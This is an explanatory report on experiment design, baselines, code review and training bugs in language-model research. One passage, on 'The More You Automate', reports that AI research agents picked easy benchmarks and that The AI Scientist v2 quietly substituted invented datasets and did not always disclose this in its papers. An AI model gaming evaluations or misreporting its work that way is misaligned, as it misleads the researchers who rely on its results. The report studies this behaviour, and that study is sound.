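A table of results can only cover a small search space, and *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) argues that results from small spaces often fail to carry over to larger ones. It instead trains a sample of designs and fits a model that predicts the rest, which works for spaces of up to 10^21 designs. The sample for one such benchmark was 60,000 networks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The predictions can be more accurate than a table, probably because the fit averages out the noise in individual runs. NAS-Bench-101, which is a table, used the same training settings for every design, so a design that needs a different learning rate looks worse than it is.

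### Marin's open experiment records

Marin, a project led from Stanford, publishes its experiments as well as its models. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) calls it an "open lab" that shares code, data, settings and training logs. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to their public discussions and logs, often with a short conclusion. Many of the conclusions are negative, such as the finding that adding reformatted text from Wikipedia, research papers or a question-and-answer site late in training brought no major improvement. One entry on filtering data is marked as a loose end that someone should pursue.

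Outsiders have already used such records in their research. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 public runs, many of them from Marin. They gave language models the first 20% of a run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Adding records of related runs to the prompt reduced the error in predicted loss curves by 39%. This comparison required only inference, though other parts of the study involved new training.

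The quality of the logs limited the results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the last value, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 on loss curves from well-documented projects but 0.31 on runs that individual users had uploaded with sparse logs. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

### Checking whether a baseline fits

A released model can also serve as the baseline for a new method, which saves the compute of training a new baseline. The comparison is valid only if the method is the main difference.

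| Condition | What to compare | Risk if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset version, filtering and number of tokens | Better data pass for a better method |
| Tokenizer | How the text is split into tokens | Losses per token are not comparable |
| Tuning effort | Number of settings tried for each method | The method with more tuning wins |
| Scale | Model size and length of training | A gain at small scale may shrink or vanish |
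| Evaluation code | Prompts, scoring rules and choice of checkpoint | A change in scoring passes for a change in ability |

Losses per token aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 2.80 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes of text, while the new model has a loss of 3.00 per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. The baseline has the lower loss per token, but its loss per byte is 0.70 and the new model's is 0.67. Dividing by the average bytes per token makes the losses comparable, though the two models may still have been trained on different amounts of text.

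Some groups publish models specifically as baselines. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* provides models in four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on several datasets with the same tokenizer and training setup. It also includes scores for every intermediate checkpoint. A researcher with a new dataset can train one model with that setup and compare it with the published ones.

Before relying on a baseline, a researcher should score it with her own evaluation code, which requires only inference. If she can't reproduce the published result, her scores aren't comparable with the published ones. She also needs to know how much scores vary between repeated runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between seeds could reach 2 percentage points of accuracy at 1 billion parameters. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation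 of 2.8 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be chance. Even a baseline that passes these checks becomes less reliable if many people tune their methods against it.

### How a weak baseline creates a false gain

The 2019 paper that introduced LAMB, an optimizer for very large batches, reported that LAMB beat the standard optimizer Adam when training the language model BERT with batches of 16,384 sequences or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retrained BERT with better settings for Adam. With batches of 32,768, Adam reached a loss of 1.277, against 1.342 for LAMB, and did better on a question-answering test after the same number of steps. LAMB's reported advantage had come from a poorly tuned baseline. This doesn't prove that Adam is the better optimizer, since more tuning might have improved LAMB too.

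The problem was still common years later. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), which is also on Marin's list of experiments, compared 11 optimizers after carefully tuning each one. Most of the claimed speedups over AdamW, a variant of Adam, disappeared. The best alternatives were still faster, but only by a factor of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The ranking also changed during training, so stopping a comparison early could give the wrong winner.

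Even slight mistuning of the baseline can produce a large apparent speedup, because loss falls slowly with compute. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178. If a bad learning rate leaves the baseline's reducible loss 4% too high, the baseline needs 1.04^(1/0.178), or about 1.25, times as much compute to reach the loss it would have had with a good learning rate. A new optimizer with no advantage would then appear 1.25 times as fast.

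An outdated baseline has the same effect, even if its developers tuned it well at the time. A model trained with a new method can easily beat Pythia on MMLU because of better data or longer training, and the researcher may credit the method instead. The safer baseline is a current model trained in the same way but without the method.

### Why companies seldom publish their records

Biderman and colleagues noted in 2023 that most research on how models develop during training used models that outsiders couldn't get. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for lack of compute. Another group had already trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design from different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each, but the checkpoints are not public. Training those models again would take about 100,000 GPU-hours at 25% utilization. Magnusson and colleagues point out that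 the DCLM project released its best dataset and a model trained on it, but not the models from the experiments used to choose that dataset.

Companies rarely explain such decisions, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A shared log saves colleagues from repeating a run, and publishing it would do the same for competitors. A record of failures may help them most, because competitors can't tell from a finished model what its developers tried and abandoned. Copyright is another obstacle, since the data order is of little use without the data, which may be copyrighted. McLeish and colleagues note that the Pile has been taken down over copyright. Preparing a usable release also takes work, and it led the Pythia team to train everything twice.

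These reasons are weaker when the results have little commercial value. Google researchers produced NAS-Bench-101, for example, which covers small image classifiers that no company would sell. For commercial language models, even full disclosure by current standards would leave out most of what a researcher needs. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose about pretraining, and its compute measures cover the final training run. A company could report the compute, hardware and duration of that run without releasing any logs from earlier experiments.

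## Designing one set of runs to answer many questions

When no published run can answer a question, researchers have to train new models, but they don't need separate runs for every question. Statisticians developed experimental designs that use the same measurements for many comparisons, first in farming and later in medicine. The same designs work for training runs, where planning reduces the compute needed for experiments.

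### One baseline for many changes

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether each of k changes to its training recipe lowers the loss. The baseline is the same for every change, so the laboratory can compare all k changes with one larger group of baseline runs instead of training a new baseline for each.

Repeated runs of the same recipe differ by chance, with a standard deviation σ. If the laboratory runs each change n times and the baseline m times, the variance of each comparison is σ²(1/n + 1/m), and the total number of runs is kn + m. A good design keeps both numbers low. Their product, divided by σ², is

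(1/n + 1/m)(kn + m) = k + 1 + m/n + kn/m

The product of the variance and the total number of runs is smallest when the baseline gets √k times as many runs as each change (m = √k × n). The product is then (√k + 1)²σ². For separate pairs with r runs on each side, the variance is 2σ²/r and the total is 2kr, so the product is 4kσ². Separate pairs therefore need 4k/(√k + 1)² times as many runs as a shared baseline for the same precision.

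With nine changes and four runs of each, the baseline gets 12 runs and the total is 48. Each comparison has a variance of σ²(1/4 + 1/12) = σ²/3. If each change had its own baseline, matching that variance would take six runs of each change and six of each baseline, or 108 in all. With one shared baseline that gets the same number of runs as each change, it would take 60 in all.

The ratio is 1.8 for four changes and 3.3 for a hundred, and it never exceeds four. With very many changes, the baseline adds almost nothing to the number of runs per change, which halves that number. The baseline's average is also almost exact, which halves the variance of each comparison.

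This design is less suited to ranking the changes against each other. In the example, a comparison between two changes has a variance of σ²/2, because each has only four runs. All nine comparisons with the baseline also use the same baseline runs, so if those happen to turn out badly, every change looks better than it is. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of medical trials, notes that sharing a control group lowers the chance of at least one false positive but raises the chance of two or more. The expected number of false positives stays the same.

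### Platform trials in medicine

A platform trial compares several treatments, often with one control group, and can add or drop treatments as it goes. One of the largest was RECOVERY, which tested treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) recount in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* that the trial began in March 2020 with four drugs and one usual-care group. Two patients joined the usual-care group for every one who received a given drug, the ratio the √k rule gives for four treatments. The investigators aimed for 12,000 patients, with 2,000 per drug and 4,000 in usual care. By the formula above, separate trials of equal precision would have needed about 21,300.

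The RECOVERY trial produced a result for one drug, dexamethasone, within three months. According to the review *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, 23% of the 2,104 patients assigned to it died within 28 days, compared with 26% of the 4,321 in usual care. In its first two years, the trial evaluated 14 treatments in adults and enrolled more than 45,000 patients.

Sharing also takes extra time to set up. In *Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial*, Park, Sharif and colleagues (2022) simulated testing ten treatments that entered on the same dates as those in a long-running prostate cancer trial. Ten separate trials cost a median of 57.5% more than one shared platform, but the platform took 1.31 years to set up, compared with 0.65 for a single two-group trial. Most of the saving came from the five treatments that started together. For the five that joined later,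 separate trials cost only 13% more, because fewer treatments were sharing the platform. The cost figures are based on estimates from 16 experts.

### Testing every factor in every run

The RECOVERY trial first tested four drugs, and each patient could join only one group, so assigning more patients to one drug left fewer for the others. From April 2020 the investigators added most new treatments using a factorial design, which let the same patient take part in several comparisons at once.

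In a factorial design, each factor is a setting that can be on or off, and the runs cover combinations of settings. The effect of a factor is estimated as the difference between the average loss of all the runs with it and the average loss of all the runs without it. In a balanced design each group has half of the N runs, so the variance of this estimate is σ²(2/N + 2/N) = 4σ²/N, however many factors there are. If the N runs were instead divided into separate pairs for each of k factors, the variance would be 4kσ²/N, so a factorial design can reach the same variance with up to k times fewer runs.

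For the nine changes above, 12 runs would give the same precision as 48 runs with a shared baseline or 108 runs in separate pairs. The Plackett–Burman design, a standard 12-run plan, can test up to 11 factors. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of therapy for depression that needed 632 participants to detect a small effect. Seven separate experiments of that size would need 4,424 participants.

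The full saving requires that the factors don't interact, meaning that the effect of one doesn't depend on whether the others are on. If they do interact, the design gives each factor's average effect across combinations, which may differ from its effect in the combination the laboratory plans to use.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has three possible changes: a new optimizer (A), extra normalization (B) and a gate that filters the output of attention layers (C). The loss without any of them is 3.00. On their own, A lowers it by 0.06, B by 0.04 and C by 0.02. The losses below are invented and ignore chance variation. In the last column, A and B partly fix the same problem, so using both lowers the loss by 0.04 less than the sum of their separate effects.

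| Changes in the run | In the half design? | Loss without interaction | Loss if A and B overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A | Yes | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| B | Yes | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| C | Yes | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| A and B | No | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| A and C | No | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| B and C | No | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| A, B and C | Yes | 2.88 | 2.92 |

Without an interaction, the four runs with A average 2.91 and the four without it average 2.97, which gives the correct effect of −0.06. A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations. The half marked "yes" gives the same two averages for A from four runs, and it also gives the correct effects for B and C.

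With the interaction, the gate still lowers the loss by 0.02 in every combination, and comparing all eight runs shows this. In the half design, however, the runs with the gate average (2.98 + 2.92)/2 = 2.95 and those without it average (2.94 + 2.96)/2 = 2.95, so the gate appears to do nothing. If A and B overlapped by 0.08 instead of 0.04, the gate would appear to raise the loss.

The mistake arises because, in these four runs, the gate is on exactly when A and B are both on or both off. The design therefore can't separate the gate's effect from the interaction between A and B, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Running more seeds would reduce the noise but not this error. Running the other four combinations would fix it. Those four alone give an effect of −0.04 for the gate, and averaging the estimates from the two halves gives the correct −0.02.

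Testing one change at a time also takes four runs (none, A, B and C) and estimates the gate's effect correctly. But it misses the overlap, so it predicts a loss of 2.88 for all three changes together instead of 2.92.

### Factorial sweeps of language-model components

*ATMA* (Akbar, 2026) ran a complete factorial sweep to choose a model design for long texts. It crossed three types of attention with five kinds of regularization and three on-off settings, one of which added a recurrent memory. For each of the 120 combinations, it trained one model on about 1 billion tokens. The main test was whether a model could recall five tokens from a text of 64,000 tokens.

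With Akbar's new attention type, Polar, adding memory improved recall in all 20 matched comparisons, by 47.8 percentage points on average. With RoPE, a common way of encoding token positions, recall was zero with or without memory. Recall with Polar but no memory averaged only about 2.5%, so a researcher who started from RoPE and changed one thing at a time would probably have rejected both Polar and memory. Memory improved recall by about 17 points on average across the three attention types, but that figure doesn't describe its effect in any of them.

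Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a fractional design to test five published improvements to small language models. He trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each, for a total of 32 runs on 300 million tokens each. Together, the runs take roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or a few GPU-hours at 25% utilization. Testing each improvement separately, by comparing runs with and without it, would have needed 160 runs for the same precision.

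Splitting layers into many small expert networks lowered the loss by 0.098 on average. The reduction was 0.051 for the Muon optimizer, 0.037 for replacing most attention layers with a recurrent design, and 0.019 for extra normalization. The gains were mostly additive. If interactions among three or more components are negligible, Muon lowers the loss by about 0.063 without the recurrent layers and by 0.038 with them.

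The fifth component, a gate on the attention output, lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the plain model, but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. Based on the single and pairwise effects he reports, adding the gate alone should raise the loss by about 0.001. The gap of 0.02 is about four times the typical chance variation in such a comparison, which also suggests that interactions among three or more components are not negligible. Some of the pairwise results may therefore be partly three-way interactions, which this design can't separate from them.

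A team can reduce this risk by adding a few runs after the initial fraction of combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent with eight of the 16 possible combinations. Those eight did not include the combination predicted to be best from each component's individual effect, and the researchers ran that one afterwards.

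### Adding experiments to a run already planned

Researchers can use a large training run to study extra questions if what they add is small enough not to disturb it. The simplest additions are measurements, such as more frequent checkpoints or another benchmark, which don't affect training.

Small changes to the training data can let one run serve several experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) conducted ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Nine changed the training text, for example by inserting facts about fictional entities or answers to benchmark questions. Together the ten experiments modified 1.8% of the data. Five repeated earlier studies, and all reproduced the original findings. The run takes about 2,100 GPU-hours at 25% utilization, so ten separate runs of that size would take about 21,000.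 Ten teams with different questions could share the same model.

Bordt and Pawelczyk checked in advance whether the experiments would affect each other. They took a partly trained checkpoint and trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, measuring the outcomes of all the experiments after each test. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another. The method can detect such effects, because when they inserted the answers to one science benchmark, accuracy on a related benchmark rose by 6.2 points. The method did not suit one of the ten experiments, which concerned memorized text.

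*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) combined inserted texts with a factorial design. Its eight models covered every combination of two sizes, two amounts of training data, and inserted texts present or absent. The texts covered copyright, privacy and leaked test questions. Each text appeared a random number of times, from 0 to 256, and those with zero copies served as a control group. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset. The models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through more data. Three more models, each trained with inserted texts from only one area, gave matching results, so the areas hardly interfered with each other.

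Questions that share a run can interfere with each other, which limits how many one run can answer. To measure how much a model reveals about its training data, auditors used to do many training runs, randomly including or omitting a single test example in each. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) randomly includes or omits many examples in a single run, then compares the model's scores on the two groups. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain that examples in the same run can weaken each other's signal, especially if they are similar. Their method selects examples that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on the scores of other examples.

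Shared runs suit questions about small parts of the data. They are less suited to questions about the optimizer or the network, because those affect everything the model learns. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that developers rarely add experiments to their runs for fear of harming the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model, trained with experiments added, had 55.15% accuracy on unrelated questions, compared with 55.51% for a similar model without them. A company would still not want deliberate backdoors or leaked test answers in a product, so only harmless additions are likely in commercial runs.

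### Choosing the questions, records and seeds

If the changes are alternatives, such as five optimizers, comparing each one with a shared baseline is the natural choice. A factorial design suits changes that the laboratory might use together.

One person or small group should settle the list of questions, the baseline and the main measure for each question before launch. In the RECOVERY trial, a government advisory group prioritized the first treatments, and interim results went to an independent committee, not to the investigators. Contributors should also agree early on how to share credit. In *Barriers and Facilitators of Platform Trials* (McLennan, Griessbach and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 people who had worked on platform trials, one respondent complained that a grant's lead investigator gets more career credit than others who may have contributed as much.

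The team also has to decide in advance what to record. At a minimum, it should save the random seeds, data order, code version, hardware, all losses and scores, and enough checkpoints to determine when something changed.

The number of seeds depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To detect an effect of size d 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the standard error must be at most d/2.8. A factorial design then needs N = 4 × (2.8σ/d)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in seed. That is about 32 runs for an effect of σ and eight for an effect of 2σ. Testing many effects at once requires more runs.

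These calculations need a good estimate of σ, which comes from repeated runs. With only one seed, Sengupta had to infer the noise from the spread of the effects, and the estimate was about six times too high. With that estimate, only three of the five components clearly mattered. The second seed showed that the extra normalization and several interactions did too.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

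A joint sweep can't start until all its questions are ready. Suppose nine proposals arrive one week apart and the team waits for the last one. The proposals wait a total of 36 weeks (8 + 7 + ... + 0). If sharing a baseline saves 60 runs, at 10 GPU-hours per run and $2 per GPU-hour, the team saves $1,200, or about $33 per week of waiting, which few teams would accept. At 1,000 GPU-hours per run, the saving is about $3,300 per week of waiting, and the delay may be worthwhile.

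Planning takes time as well. In McLennan and colleagues' survey, 33 of the 37 people who answered a question about planning time said that a platform trial takes longer to plan than a conventional one. A joint sweep also prevents a team from using the result of one experiment to choose the next.

Researchers can instead run the baseline first and add changes as they arrive, but then the comparison may be out of date. Medical researchers face this problem when the patients or their care change during a trial. In *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024) studied a trial that adds a second treatment partway through, and found that the √k rule generally no longer gives the best split. If the second treatment is added after half of the patients have been enrolled, and can be compared only with controls enrolled in the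 same period, the best plan is to run two separate trials.

AI researchers have an advantage here, because they can repeat an old baseline run with the current code. If a few repeats match the old results on every measure that matters, the rest of the old runs are probably still usable.

### When the shared baseline is wrong

A fault in a shared baseline affects every comparison with it. If the baseline is poorly tuned, as in the LAMB study, all nine changes may appear to help. Extra seeds don't reveal the fault, because all 12 baseline runs have it. If nearly every change beats the baseline, the team should suspect the baseline. It can still compare the changes with each other, since those comparisons don't use the baseline.

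A baseline can also look sound on one measure and be unreliable on another. Akbar trained one control design three times, and the final losses on texts of the usual training length were almost identical, from 2.813 to 2.816. On texts of 256,000 tokens, the losses were 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07. A team with only one of these runs could have reached very different conclusions about a new method for long texts, depending on which run it had. Akbar couldn't determine the cause because the runs differed in GPU type or in how they divided their batches, and they had no recorded common seed.

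## Checking code and experiment plans before a run

Researchers can find some faults in a baseline or an experiment before training starts. They can check, in increasing order of resources needed, whether someone has already answered the question, whether the planned runs can distinguish between the competing hypotheses, whether the code matches the plan, and whether a tiny run behaves as expected, which is the only check that needs experiment compute.

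### Checking the question and the plan

Anthropic expects that once AI models can run experiments, the question will become which ones are worth running. Searching papers and public logs answers this for some experiments within hours. For example, someone who checks Marin's records could avoid repeating one of its failed experiments. But papers that agree may have used the same faulty code, so agreement is stronger evidence when the research groups used different software.

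To check a plan, a researcher writes down the result that each hypothesis predicts and compares the gap between the predictions with chance variation. Suppose one hypothesis is that a change lowers the loss by 0.02, another is that it does nothing, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. With one run of each recipe, a real effect of 0.02 would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. Under the earlier rule for the number of seeds, the team needs eight runs in all. If it doesn't have enough compute for them, it should probably drop the experiment.

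AI systems that plan their own research make mistakes that a reader could catch before a run. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two such systems on an invented classification task with 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty. One system, Agent Laboratory, picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The other, The AI Scientist v2, chose the easiest kind of benchmark 18% of the time, but 47% when its instructions included the best known scores. The plans contained these choices, so the researchers could study them without running the experiments.

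### Comparing the code with the plan

A good plan still fails if the code doesn't follow it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether AI models notice when research code departs from the paper that describes it, a task much like comparing code with a plan. The test used 92 real mismatches from bug reports and reproduction studies, and another 543 created by GPT-5. The best of 22 models found only 43 of the 92 real ones. False alarms were less of a problem. When the researchers checked a sample of additional findings by hand, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct. Missed mismatches are the greater danger, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but has no reason to question a report that finds no problems.

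Models had the most trouble with steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the way a model usually takes a claim from the paper and looks for the matching code. They added agents that start from the code and look for a matching description. With GPT-5.4, this raised the number of mismatches found from 54 to 74 of the 92 and used 7% more tokens. About 94% of the reports were correct. A simpler version without filtering found almost as many mismatches, but a quarter of its reports were wrong.

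Liu and colleagues also tried the system on 20 recent conference papers, and it reported 45 valid mismatches and three invalid ones. They selected the papers themselves, so the average of more than two valid mismatches per paper may not be typical. Neither study measures how well models find ordinary bugs, because the 92 cases exclude them.

*The More You Automate* tested an auditor that looked for faulty methods, such as letting test data into the training set. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. It also flagged 30% of the sound projects. Half of the test projects had a fault, but if only one in ten did, more than three quarters of the projects it flagged would be sound. A check before launch would have less evidence, because the logs don't exist yet.

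Companies have begun to use AI reviewers on their own code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that its reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That figure may not apply to research runs, because users notice when a website breaks, but a silent error in training can produce a believable result that nobody reports as an incident.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code review tool found issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those shorter than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although engineers may ignore some bad findings without marking them. The figures don't show how many bugs the tool missed.

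### Human review as the next constraint

If AI writes more code and people read it no faster than before, unread code piles up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

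Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from human reviewers also fell, from 39% to 21%, but because the total grew, people still commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before.

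He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is somewhat reassuring for product code, but reversals would be a weaker measure of errors in research code, where a silent error may never be noticed. Pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for their size. The company kept up mainly by sending less work through human review.

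*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of the difference comes from who these people are.

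More AI researchers would therefore not remove the need for human attention, and might increase it. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. For research code, one sensible basis for that decision is how much compute a fault could waste.

### The gradient-accumulation error

Some faults persist in code that anyone can read. One of the best-documented examples involves gradient accumulation, a way of training with batches too large for a GPU's memory. The code splits each batch into mini-batches and computes a gradient for each, which measures how the loss changes with every weight. It then combines the gradients and updates the weights once. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

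Let Sᵢ be the total loss on mini-batch i, mᵢ its number of tokens and G the number of mini-batches. The loss per token for the whole batch is

correct loss = (S₁ + ... + S_G) / (m₁ + ... + m_G)

Much of the widely used training code computed an average for each mini-batch and then averaged those:

faulty loss = (S₁/m₁ + ... + S_G/m_G) / G

The two agree if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. Suppose instead that one has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. The correct loss is (1,800 + 300)/1,000 = 2.1, but the faulty formula gives 2.5. It also gives each token in the short mini-batch nine times as much influence on the weights as a token in the long one.

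According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), one researcher noticed the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning models, then reproduced it with a simple test. The company kept the batch at 16 texts but split it into mini-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The loss curves should have matched, but more splitting gave a higher loss.

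One theory was that rounding errors caused the effect, but other researchers had seen it with more precise arithmetic too. Unsloth then removed the division by the number of tokens, and the curves matched, so the fault had to be in that division. The fix is to count the tokens in all the mini-batches first and divide the total loss by that count.

Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If short texts have a lower loss per token than long ones, the faulty loss is too low. A check for this error should therefore look for any difference between the curves.

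The error lasted so long partly because it does little harm in pretraining, where code usually packs text into mini-batches of equal length. It does more harm in fine-tuning, where answers vary in length. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open fine-tuning project, traces a problem in its own training largely to this error. The project switched to summing the losses, which counts all tokens equally.

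Hugging Face has since corrected the fault in its Transformers library. But its *Transformers documentation* warns that a custom loss function must include the token count, or the software divides by the number of mini-batches instead.

### What the error did to published results

In April 2026, 18 months after the fix, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues) reported the same error in two other popular training packages, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. It also reported a worse error in DeepSpeed, a library that both packages use. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in ordinary memory to save GPU memory, it passed on only the first mini-batch's gradient and silently dropped the rest.

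They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with each error present or fixed, three times per version.

| Version | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors present | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Separate package, verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer error lowered performance by about 5 points. Fixing the averaging added 0.6 to 0.8 points, which could be chance with only three runs per version, but the fix clearly made the training loss less erratic.

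Together the errors had misled a line of research. Several papers had reported that mixing learning from examples with reinforcement learning beat the standard practice of doing one after the other. Some of the baselines in these comparisons ran on software with the optimizer error, but the mixed methods did not. With the errors fixed, the standard approach scored 57.0 on a set of math benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. Poor training settings, rather than a bug, had weakened the baseline for that method.

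Some differences in averaging are deliberate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a choice in reinforcement learning between counting every token equally and counting every answer equally. Counting every token equally gives long answers more influence, and two runs that differ only in this line of code can produce models that write answers of different lengths. A reviewer needs to see the plan to know which option the researcher intended.

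### What to test in a tiny run

A tiny run can expose bugs when researchers know what the result should be. An untrained language model usually gives every token about the same probability, so its loss should start near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. A much lower value may mean the code is dividing by too many tokens, for example by counting the padding that fills out short texts. If a model can't memorize a handful of texts after many repetitions, the training code is probably broken.

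Researchers can also set a known limit on the score a sound method should reach. *The More You Automate* did this by giving 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a sound method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had used smaller or invented datasets in place of the ones supplied, rather than training on the test data, and it did not always disclose the substitution in its final papers.

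The tiny run should keep the features most likely to cause errors. A run on a single GPU with one mini-batch per update would not have revealed either error in the table above. A better test uses texts of different lengths, several mini-batches, at least two GPUs and the memory settings of the full run. Limozin and colleagues found the errors by comparing packages that different teams had written. The optimizer error made the gradients much smaller than in verl, so even a short comparison might have revealed it.

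### When a review is worth its cost

The expected net saving from a review is

p × r × C − c

where p is the chance of a fault that would spoil the run, r is the chance that the review catches it, C is the cost of the compute at risk and c is the cost of the review. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* puts an average automated review at $15 to $25. The example below uses $20 and assumes that the review catches a third of faults, as in Anthropic's test on product bugs. A human review takes four hours at $100 an hour and catches half. The chance of a fault is 5%.

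The small run uses one of the mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues tested and takes 6.65 × 10^19 FLOP. The large run takes 10^24 FLOP. The cost estimates for both are based on 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at risk | $150 | $2.2 million |
| Expected saving, automated review ($20) | $2.50 | $37,000 |
| Expected saving, human review ($400) | $3.75 | $55,000 |

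Neither review pays for itself on the small run, but both easily do on the large one. The automated review breaks even at $1,200 of compute, or 600 GPU-hours, and the human review breaks even at $16,000. If 100 small runs share the same code, $15,000 of compute is at risk, and an automated review would save $250 on average.

The chance of a fault is the least certain of these numbers. The formula also leaves out the losses from a wrong conclusion, which can far exceed the cost of the compute, as the papers with faulty baselines show. But a false alarm that takes an engineer 15 minutes costs $25 of her time, more than the automated review.

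### Why further checks add less

Each repeated review saves less than the one before because fewer faults remain. If every automated review of the large run caught a third of the remaining faults, the second would save about $24,000 and even the nineteenth would pay for itself. In practice the savings should shrink much faster, because a model that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again. In Liu and colleagues' system, where agents discuss each mismatch, the results stopped improving after two rounds of discussion. A different kind of check, such as a tiny run or a comparison with another package, is more likely to find the remaining faults.

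Later fixes also bring smaller gains when researchers fix the most damaging faults first. In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, correcting the average added little after the optimizer fix. A fix to a shared library helps everyone who updates it, so later reviewers have fewer common errors to catch and must look for faults specific to one experiment.

As faults become rarer, a larger share of a reviewer's alarms is false. If only one project in 50 had a fault, about 95% of the alarms from the auditor in *The More You Automate* would be false. At that rate, a team may do better to launch the run and watch it closely, especially if the remaining faults appear only at full scale.

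## Diagnosing crashed and faulty runs

Some faults get through every check and appear only after launch. The job may crash, the training may become unstable, a silent error may spoil the result, or the evaluation may be wrong. The best place to start a diagnosis depends on which of these happened.

| Problem | First evidence to look at | Cheap test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The earliest error on any machine | Restart from the last checkpoint on other machines | A crash at the same step suggests code or data; a clean run suggests hardware |
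| Unstable training | Loss and gradients just before the jump | Replay those steps with nothing changed | A second jump suggests data or settings; no jump suggests hardware or chance |
| Silent error | Recent changes to code and software versions | Run a few steps on a simple version that the team trusts | A difference larger than rounding suggests a bug |
| Faulty measurement | The model's actual answers | Score a released model with a known result | A wrong score for that model too suggests the evaluation |

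### Which test to run first

If each test confirms or rules out one cause, testing causes in descending order of p/c takes the least time or compute on average, where p is the probability of the cause and c is the time or compute its test takes. The most likely cause is therefore not always the one to test first.

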